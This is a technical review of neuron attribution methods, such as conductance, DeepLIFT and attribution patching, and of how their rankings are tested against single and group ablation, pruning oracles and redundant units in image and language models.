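# Testing neuron attribution rankings with ablation curves and planted ground truth

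## Hidden units, attribution scores and the ways to test them

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers between the input and the output are the activations of the network's hidden units. Training determines what each hidden unit responds to. A unit attribution method scores each hidden unit by its contribution to some output, such as the network's score for the label "sports car" or the log probability of the next word. Sorting the units by attribution score gives a ranking.

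The word "unit" covers components of different sizes. In image networks it usually means a convolutional channel, or filter, which is a grid of neurons that respond to the same small pattern at different positions in the image. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) scores each of the 5,484 filters in an Inception image classifier by adding up the scores of its neurons. Language models are mostly transformers, which alternate attention blocks, where information moves between word positions, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. A neuron in these models is usually one of the MLP's inner activations, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down projection, the matrix that mixes the activations back into the model's running state. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)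 argues for scoring these activations instead of the mixed outputs that earlier studies called "neurons", because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which makes a single activation a more natural unit than a coordinate of the mixed output. Some studies instead score one output row of a weight matrix.

One reason to rank units is to find out how a network reaches its answers. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) looks for the channel that pushes an image classifier most strongly towards "sports car" over "convertible", and in most of the paper's pictures that channel responds to the top of the car. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) scores the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, keeps the top five in each layer,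 and searches for groups that repeatedly appear together. Rankings also guide pruning, which deletes low-scoring units to shrink a network, and editing, which aims to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) ranks the neurons of vision-language models to pick a task-critical set for steering, and *CRANE* (2026) scores MLP neurons to find those that serve a particular language in a multilingual model.

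These aims can require different lists of units. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that someone who prunes or edits a model may need only the units that change the output directly. Someone who wants to predict how the model will generalise should also include some units that feed later units, even if removing them barely changes the output.

### The scoring rules

Let $F(x)$ be the output under study, $x$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. Splitting the network at one layer gives $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the layer's activations from the input and $G$ computes the output from those activations. Unit $j$ has the activation $y_j = H_j(x)$.

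The simplest score is the **activation** itself, $y_j(x)$. Computing it requires only running the network, but it leaves out everything that happens after the unit. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, even though later weights can turn it into evidence against the label. Leino and colleagues add that a unit can be highly active on an input without contributing to the prediction.

**Gradient times activation** brings in the rest of the network:

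$$y_j(x)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{x}$$

The gradient is the slope of the output as the unit's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero and the slope stayed constant. Shilov and colleagues rank their neurons by the absolute value of this product, with the log probability of the model's top next word as $F$. The estimate can be badly wrong because the slope can change. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is $10+\epsilon$, for a small positive $\epsilon$, the slope is 1, so the product is $10+\epsilon$ even though the output is only $\epsilon$.

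**Internal influence**, from Leino and colleagues, averages the gradient over many inputs and leaves the activation out:

$$\int \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{H(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The user chooses where to cut the network (the slice), which output to explain (the quantity of interest), and which inputs to average over (the distribution of interest, $P$). The quantity may be one class score or the difference between two, as in the sports car example. The distribution may be a single image, all images of a class, or the straight line between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$. Averaging over that line gives $\int_0^1 \partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))/\partial y_j\,d\alpha$, the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues compared with their own method. They object that its sign can be wrong. If a unit's activation goes from 0 to −1 and the output equals the activation, the unit has lowered the output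 by 1, but its internal influence is +1.

Their own method, **conductance**, starts from integrated gradients, a rule for scoring inputs such as pixels. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Every pixel acts on the output through the hidden layer, so the chain rule splits its gradient into one term per hidden unit. The conductance of unit $j$ collects the terms that run through that unit, over all pixels:

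$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Computed literally, this needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly and limited one of their experiments to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that most of the work is unnecessary. Call the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x'+\alpha(x-x')$. Its $i$-th coordinate moves at the constant speed $d\gamma_i/d\alpha = x_i-x_i'$. Put that speed in place of the difference, and move the sum inside the integral:

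$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The bracket is the chain rule for how fast the unit's activation changes as the input moves along the line, and the individual pixels drop out. What remains is the formula for path integrated gradients, the general form of integrated gradients for any route from start to finish, with the hidden layer in the place of the input. Its authors named this form neuron integrated gradients. It is the same quantity as conductance, and a program can approximate it with a Riemann sum over $n$ evenly spaced points $x^{(i)} = x'+\frac{i}{n}(x-x')$:

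$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(i)})}{\partial y_j}\left(y_j(x^{(i)})-y_j(x^{(i-1)})\right)$$

Each step needs one ordinary gradient and one subtraction for all units of the layer at once. With $n=1$, the sum reduces to the gradient at $x$ times the change in activation from the baseline. If the baseline activation is zero, single-step conductance is therefore gradient times activation.

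Summing the integral over all units of the layer gives $\int_0^1 (dF/d\alpha)\,d\alpha = F(x)-F(x')$, so the scores in a layer add up to the change in output from baseline to input. This is the **sum property**, which many papers call completeness. It holds when everything the output depends on passes through the layer. The MLP neurons of one transformer layer do not meet that condition because the model's running state bypasses them.

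Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that the path through the hidden layer need not be monotone. As the input moves steadily from black to the full image, a hidden activation may rise and then fall again. A unit can thus end where it began and still have a large conductance, if the output was sensitive to it on the way up and insensitive on the way down. Resetting that unit to its baseline value would not change the output, so a gap between conductance and a measured effect need not be a numerical error.

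**DeepLIFT**, from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares a network's activations on an input with those on a reference input, without evaluating points in between. A unit's difference is its activation on the input minus its activation on the reference. DeepLIFT starts with the difference at the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that fed it. In a linear layer, each unit's share is its weight times its difference. At a nonlinear function, the Rescale rule replaces the slope used by gradient methods with the ratio of the function's change in output to its change in input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. The shares add up to the total difference by design, so DeepLIFT has the sum property. It needs only one backward pass. However, two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different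 scores if their internal structures differ.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) also works backwards, but it divides up the output score itself rather than a difference from a reference. In a linear layer, each unit gets a share of the score, called its relevance, in proportion to what it fed forward. At an activation function, relevance passes through unchanged under the identity rule, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out. Ideally, each layer's relevances add up to the output score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for pixels, but hidden units receive relevance along the way, so the method can also rank neurons. According to the DeepLIFT paper, the original rules, without the adjustments for numerical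 stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. LRP is now a family of rules, and the comparisons on language models include one of its descendants, RelP.

Units from different layers are also hard to rank in one list, because a score of 0.1 may mean something different in an early layer than in a late one. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by first defining relevance for walks, which are chains with one neuron per layer from input to output. The relevance of all walks sums to 1, and a neuron's relevance is the sum over the walks through it. Earlier LRP procedures for hidden neurons specify how to propagate relevance and when to stop, but they don't guarantee comparable results across layers.

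The last method on the list approximates an experiment. Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed or sampled value so that its information is lost. The ablation value may be zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its activation on another input. Activation patching takes the new value from a contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in": overwriting activations from the first prompt with those from the second locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and leaves out the parts that register that the sentence is in English. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the measure of behaviour, the effect of patching unit $j$ is

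$$I_j = \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}} \mid y_j \leftarrow y_j(x^{\text{noise}})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Each unit needs its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per position, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate. **Attribution patching** (AtP) replaces the experiment with its linear estimate:

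$$\hat I_j = \big(y_j(x^{\text{noise}})-y_j(x^{\text{clean}})\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{x^{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit. Replacing the noise activation with zero turns the formula into gradient times activation with the sign reversed, so the two methods share their weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate misses units that matter. The unit may feed into a flat part of a nonlinear function, where the slope is near zero even though a large change would have a large effect. Or the unit's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers may nearly cancel, so that a small error in one of them reduces the estimate to about zero.

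The "integrated gradients" in Arora and colleagues can be confused with conductance, but they interpolate the unit's activation, not the input. Their formula moves one unit from its value on the contrasting prompt to its actual value while the input stays fixed, whereas conductance moves the whole network together. The integral of a slope along a path is the difference between the endpoints, so with enough steps Arora and colleagues' score equals the effect of patching that unit, apart from the sign.

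### A network with three hidden units

A small example shows how far the rules can diverge. Take a layer with three units whose activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ produce the output

$$F = \min(1,\ a+b) + 0.3c$$

All three activations are 0 on the baseline and 1 on the input, and in between they rise in step with $\alpha$. The output goes from 0 to 1.3. Units $a$ and $b$ are substitutes, since either one alone brings the first term to its maximum. Unit $c$ separately contributes a small amount.

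At the input, $a+b$ is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1. Small changes in $a$ or $b$ don't change the output, so both gradients are 0, and gradient times activation scores the three units 0, 0 and 0.3. Conductance integrates the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. While $\alpha < 0.5$, the sum $a+b = 2\alpha$ is below 1 and the gradient for each of the two units is 1; after that it is 0. The resulting scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3, as the sum property requires.

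The disagreement comes from **saturation**, which occurs when the output depends on a unit but the function is flat at the point where the method takes its slope. The DeepLIFT paper opens with the first term of this network, and its Rescale rule handles the case without an integral. The function $\min(1, a+b)$ equals $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. Between reference and input, the quantity inside the ReLU changes by −2 and the ReLU's output changes by −1, so the ratio is one half, and $a$ and $b$ get 0.5 each.

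| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching, new value 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Internal influence, straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Internal influence agrees with conductance here only because every activation runs from 0 to 1. If the third unit's activation were $0.3c$ and its output weight were 1, the function and the conductance would stay the same, but the unit's internal influence would rise from 0.3 to 1, moving it from last place to first.

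The number of steps also affects the scores. With $n=5$, the Riemann sum uses the slopes at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at only two of these points, so $a$ gets a score of 0.4 and the three scores add up to 1.1. With 101 steps, $a$ gets 0.495. Comparing the total with $F(x)-F(x')$ is a quick way to check whether $n$ is large enough.

### Why there is no ground truth to check against

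Setting $a$ to zero leaves the output at 1.3, and setting $c$ to zero lowers it by 0.3. If a unit is important when removing it lowers the output, then 0, 0 and 0.3 are the correct scores, so we can't simply say that conductance is right about this network and gradient times activation is wrong.

The result changes if "important" means that a unit suffices, alone or with others, to produce the output. If all three units start at zero, restoring $a$ or $b$ alone brings back 1 of the 1.3, while restoring $c$ alone brings back 0.3. If the units are instead added one at a time in random order, $a$ contributes 1 when it comes before $b$ and nothing when it comes after, so it contributes 0.5 on average. This average over all orders is called the Shapley value. In this network, though not in general, it equals conductance, so conductance lies between the two readings of "important".

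Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same split in terms of logic gates. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a unit is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and patching clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If a behaviour needs either A or B (an OR gate), noising one of them has no effect, but denoising finds both. If it needs A and B together (an AND gate), noising finds both and denoising one of them has no effect. Units $a$ and $b$ form an OR gate, so removing one unit at a time will always miss them.

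Mueller traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then neither rock counts as a cause by that definition. In a related case, called preemption, a second cause takes effect only when the first is missing. Language models have attention heads that behave this way. When one is ablated, a backup takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost, so the first component's effect was still visible, but the component looked much less important than it was.

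In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that effects in real networks mostly add up, which leaves each unit with some measurable share. In 2026 Shilov and colleagues found something close to a real $a$ and $b$. After the article "an", six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B promote words that begin with a vowel. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after an ablation, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping the six, together with four neurons that are active on almost everything, and zeroing all other MLP neurons in those layers gave 0.053. When they removed any one of the six from this stripped-down model, the mean divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. One of the six recovered most of the behaviour when it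 was the only one left, but removing it from the full group did almost nothing.

Not every group has this redundancy. In another group from the same study, one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A method that misses redundant units could therefore do well on one behaviour and badly on another.

In a third sense, a unit is "important" if the network still needs it after further training without it. A unit that the current network needs may not be important in this sense, because training can compensate for its loss. In the example, deleting both $a$ and $b$ lowers the output to 0.3, but further training could raise the weight on $c$ from 0.3 to 1.3 and restore the output on this input. Whether this also works on other inputs depends on whether $c$ carries the same information as $a$ and $b$.

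Mathematical properties do not settle which score is best. Even a rule that gave each of the three units a third of 1.3 would satisfy the sum property. Dhamdhere and colleagues do not claim that conductance is the only reasonable rule. A claim of that kind exists for the family of methods that includes integrated gradients, on which conductance is based, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that it is false as first stated and needs an extra axiom. Inspecting a ranking does not help much either, because a strange ranking may come from a fault in the method or from a network that really works in a strange way.

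Researchers therefore use four kinds of test. They ablate units one at a time and compare each measured effect with the score. They ablate or restore units cumulatively in ranked order and plot the output at each step as a deletion or insertion curve. They remove the top-ranked units, retrain the network and measure how much of its performance returns. They also plant a behaviour in chosen units, by training or by construction, so they know the right answer before any method ranks the units.

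## Testing scores against exact ablation of single units

The most direct way to check an attribution score is to take the unit out and see how far the output falls. The tester runs the network once intact, then once for each unit with that unit's activation fixed at an ablation value $v$, and records the drop:

$$D_j = F(x) - F(x \mid y_j \leftarrow v)$$

A layer of 1,000 units takes 1,001 runs per input. The tester then sets the list of drops beside the list of scores. Pearson correlation shows how close the pairs come to a straight line. It depends on sizes, and a handful of very large units can decide it. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order. If $d_j$ is the difference between unit $j$'s places in the two lists, then for $N$ units

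$$S = 1 - \frac{6}{N(N^2-1)}\sum_j d_j^2$$

which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for a random one. Recall counts how many of the units with the largest drops appear near the top of the ranking, which is often all that a user needs.

The measurement is exact only for the chosen $v$. The studies below set units to zero, to their activation on a black image, or to their activation on a contrasting prompt. A unit can matter under one of these choices but not under another.

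### Conductance and its rivals on image filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues used this test to compare conductance with three other rules on their Inception classifier. For each of 100 images from the ImageNet validation set, they listed the ten filters with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time, setting the filter's bias to $-\infty$ so that its output was always zero. $F$ was the predicted label's score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. They repeated the procedure for the other rules. Gradient times activation had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the measured drops in $F$, conductance 0.79, internal influence 0.487 and activation 0.07.

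Conductance thus came second in the paper that introduced it. But Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that ablating filters one by one favours gradient times activation artificially, because it is much like computing a gradient with one large step. A Taylor expansion makes the point precise. With $v=0$,

$$D_j = y_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j} - \frac{1}{2}y_j^2\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial y_j^2} + \dots$$

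and the first term is gradient times activation. One filter among thousands is usually a small change, so the later terms tend to be small as well. Conductance also draws on slopes at darker versions of the image, where all the other filters have changed too, and single ablation never puts the network into those states. So the 0.92 mainly shows that the network is close to linear in any one filter. The low figures for activation and internal influence are better evidence, since neither rule should miss a large single effect if it works.

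Using only the top ten filters also affects the numbers. All ten have high scores, so the correlation depends on differences among them, and the easier task of telling them apart from the other 5,474 filters doesn't count. Suppose that scores and drops correlate at $\rho = 0.9$ over all filters and that the selected filters have a third of the full spread in scores ($u = 1/3$). If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation within the group is

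$$\frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}} \approx 0.57$$

When attribution scores have a long tail, as they often do, the top ten keep more of the spread and the correlation falls less. The test also fails to penalize a method for leaving out an important filter, because nobody ablates that filter.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many high-conductance filters they had to remove before the classifier changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 of the 5,484 filters. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed on only 5 images. They report no such count for gradient times activation, the closest competing method, so we know that conductance finds filters that affect the prediction, but not that it finds them better than gradient times activation does.

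Their last evaluation tested the scores by classification instead of ablation. They used four sets of five ImageNet labels: one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random sets. Each label had about 50 images, 30 for training and 20 for testing. They added up each filter's scores over the training images of a label, kept the $k$ filters with the highest totals for any label, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. Random guessing would be 20% accurate. The table gives the accuracy over all four sets, next to the ablation correlations for Inception and for a second model that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

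| Method | Correlation, Inception | Correlation, sentiment model | Accuracy, 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

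Conductance now leads at every size, by 12 points with five filters and by 3.4 points, or about a dozen test images, with twenty. On the water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence was slightly better (71.95% against 70.73%). A filter can predict a label without the network using it for that label, so accuracy here measures how informative the chosen filters are, not whether the network uses them. Still, changing the test changed which of the four methods did best on the same network.

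The sentiment model has 256 convolutional filters, and the correlations are averages over 100 sentences. Internal influence scores correlate negatively with the effects of ablation in this model. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the input's embedding vector, which is a factor in the conductance formula but not in internal influence, and whose values are mostly negative in this model.

### Testing sizes with group ablation

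In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues modified this test by ablating many units at once. They scored single neurons in the two convolutional layers of a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each image they took the set $A$ of the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on an all-black image, reset the whole set to its black-image values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the scores $s_j$:

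$$\text{error} = \left|\,F(x) - F(x \mid y_A \leftarrow y_A(x')) - \sum_{j\in A}s_j\,\right|$$

The output $F$ was the pre-softmax score of the top class minus the mean score over all classes. Conductance and DeepLIFT have the sum property, so their error would be zero if $A$ were the whole layer, but this isn't guaranteed when $A$ is only part of the layer.

| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Runtime (seconds) |
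|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |

DeepLIFT's default version uses the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, so the rule accounts for the 43% lower error in the second layer. The other methods are practically tied. Shrikumar and colleagues caution against expecting a plain gradient to do as well elsewhere, because saturation can make it inaccurate. They also note that better batching would speed up their conductance code.

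This tests the size of the scores much more than their order. The set $A$ does not depend on the scores, and shuffling the scores within $A$ leaves the sum unchanged. Doubling every score would make the error much larger without changing the ranking. DeepLIFT's advantage may well carry over to rankings, but these results aren't evidence that it does.

### The pruning oracle

Pruning researchers had already tested rank order on a larger scale. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) removed each of the 4,224 convolutional filters of the image network VGG-16 in turn and recorded the change in training loss. They call the resulting ranking the oracle. Because the loss covers a whole dataset, the oracle ranks filters by their importance to the network's task rather than to one prediction.

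They tried two versions. One sorts filters by the signed change in loss, so filters whose removal lowers the loss go first. The other sorts by the absolute change. When they pruned many filters in a row from a fixed list, the absolute version kept more accuracy, even though the signed version started with filters whose individual removal lowered the loss. They attribute this to instability that builds up from large changes in either direction. The exactly measured effects of removing single filters did not add up to the effect of removing them together.

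Molchanov and colleagues then used Spearman correlation to compare the absolute oracle with criteria that need less compute. Their own criterion takes the absolute value of gradient times activation for each image, then averages over images. Without the absolute value, positive and negative products would nearly cancel over the dataset, because the average gradient is close to zero by the end of training. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), a pruning method from 1990, treats the gradient term as zero for the same reason and uses the second-order term instead.

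| Network and data | Gradient × activation, within layers | Same, all layers, raw | Same, all layers, rescaled | Mean activation, rescaled | Weight size, rescaled | OBD, all layers, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
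| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Across all layers, the raw product correlates weakly with exact ablation in all five cases, at 0.02 to 0.37. Dividing each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares raises the correlation to the level found within layers. A ranking across layers can therefore fail just because the scores' scale differs between layers, even when the method ranks the filters within each layer well.

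Rescaled gradient times activation led in every row except ImageNet, where OBD (0.72) and raw weight size (0.67) both did better. Mean activation had almost no relation to the oracle on ImageNet. The other four rows use networks that Molchanov and colleagues had adapted to a small, specialised dataset.

The oracle seems stable. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), a follow-up, oracles computed from training data and from test data had a correlation of 95.67%, and switching between them did not change the ranking of the methods. But the oracle measures importance only in the network's current state. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compares training loss just after pruning with final test accuracy, and reports Kendall rank correlations of 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18. On VGG19, choosing filters by the oracle did worse than choosing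 them at random.

### Finding the largest effects in language models

For a language model, measuring every drop is usually out of the question, so Kramár and colleagues judge attribution patching by how much measuring it saves. They sort the neurons by the absolute value of the estimate and patch them one at a time in that order until they have found the $K$ neurons with the largest true effects. If $r_j$ is neuron $j$'s place in the estimated order, the **cost of verified recall** is

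$$\text{cost}(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{j\,\in\,\text{true top }K} r_j$$

where $C_{\text{est}}$ is the cost of the estimates and the unit is one forward pass. A free and perfect ranking would cost $K$. Suppose a method puts nine of the ten most important neurons in the first ten places and the last one in place 40,000. Its cost for $K=10$ is then at least 40,000. A useless neuron near the top wastes only one run. The measure is therefore severe on missed units and lenient on false alarms, which suits a user who plans to check the top of the list anyway.

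AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, includes a fix for each of the two known causes of missed units, saturation and cancellation. The saturation fix applies to attention, where a head's queries and keys determine, through a softmax, how much it attends to each position. The softmax is flat when nearly all the attention goes to one position, so Kramár and colleagues recompute it exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after it. MLP neurons don't need this fix if the score uses the activation after the nonlinearity, because the gradient then doesn't pass through the neuron's own nonlinearity.

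The fix for cancellation, GradDrop, does apply to neurons. Take a neuron with a direct effect of 10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through one later layer. Its true effect is 1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at −10, the total comes out as 0 and the neuron drops to the bottom of the list. GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values:

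$$\hat c_j = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat I_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Blocking the later layer in the example leaves an estimate of 10. In a 12-layer model, the combined score is 10/11, or about 0.9, so the neuron can be detected again. This requires $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues tested neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair asked for the country of Barcelona, with Beijing as the contrast. Attribution patching found the important neurons with less computation than patching in random order, patching in blocks or averaging over random subsets. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the rankings of the neurons that attribution patching had missed worst. Two of the three neurons it helped most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected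 if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. When the test required finding only 90% of the top neurons, the remaining misses were a small minority.

GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting. However, a neuron that matters only for one name has a small average effect, so the "true" ranking places it low.

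### Correcting the size of the estimates

Recent work tries to repair the estimates themselves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. For a neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, with $M$ as the measured output, the corrected effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \delta\frac{\partial M}{\partial y_j} + \frac{1}{2}\delta^2\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial y_j^2}$$

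One more backward pass computes the second derivative. It has to describe the whole network downstream of the neuron, because the curvature of the neuron's own activation function was 2 to 66 times smaller than the full second derivative and almost uncorrelated with it.

The correction lowered the error on the most important neurons by 56% to 67% when the score used activations from before the nonlinearity, but by only 2% to 7% when it used activations from after it. This supports AtP*'s choice of post-activation neurons, which leave little curvature to correct. A single correction can also overshoot. On one task with Pythia-410M, where patching changed the activations a lot, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%.

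*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) reports that on a single prompt, the estimates for many neurons err in the same direction. Its method, GUIDED-AP, makes 256 exact measurements per layer: 64 on a sample of neurons spread evenly over the range of estimated effects, and 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates. It then adds the sample's median difference between measured and estimated effect to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.

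On three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, this lowered the mean absolute error by 17% on identifying the indirect object of a sentence, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The comparison method ran for the same amount of time but measured only the neurons with the largest estimates. The even sample is essential, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median from the largest estimates instead, the error went up in eight of nine settings. Those neurons are not typical of the rest.

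The gain for ranking is much smaller than these percentages. Adding the same number to the scores of all unmeasured neurons can't change their signed order, though it can change their order by absolute value. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect for both methods. The errors were also small to begin with, and after correction they were between 0.7% and 1.2% of the total effect. So on these tasks, attribution patching followed by a few hundred measurements already finds the neurons with the largest single effects in a layer.

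### What single ablation cannot see

All of these methods estimate $D_j$, which can itself be the wrong target. In the network with three hidden units, $a$ and $b$ can replace each other, so even a perfect estimate of the effect of single ablation gives both zero. Zero-Out also gives both zero, because it ranks neurons by the measured effect of ablating each one alone. Researchers have also tested Zero-Out on planted neurons.

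Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such redundancy by removing pairs of units. Their digit classifier had only 20 units in its first hidden layer, so they could test every pair. Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single ablations added together. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were classified correctly after either unit was removed alone but misclassified after both were removed.

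Redundant units would produce this pattern, but so can units whose effects simply add, because accuracy depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the network prefers "6" by a margin of 3 and each of two units contributes 2 to that margin. Removing either one leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong, although neither is a backup for the other. Measuring a continuous output such as the margin would distinguish this case from redundancy.

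Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measured a continuous output, the KL divergence, in GPT-2 small. They searched for important edges, the connections between components, once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled edges that only denoising found as OR gates, edges that only noising found as AND gates, and edges that both found as "adders". Removing a single OR edge had little effect, while removing two adder edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the labelling, since noising had already failed to find those edges. The OR edges into a component also came almost entirely from components with the same function, which is stronger evidence that they act as backups.

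Running both searches is a practical remedy. For the same number of edges, removing those found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing those found by noising alone. The difference was largest for the edge version of attribution patching.

Self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablated unit, also lowers $D_j$. Kramár and colleagues discuss measuring only the direct effect instead, holding everything downstream fixed. This removes the compensation, but it gives zero to every neuron that acts only through later layers, including all neurons at earlier word positions. GradDrop may recover some units masked by self-repair, since one of its estimates blocks the layer that compensates, but a comparison with exact patching counts their higher scores as errors.

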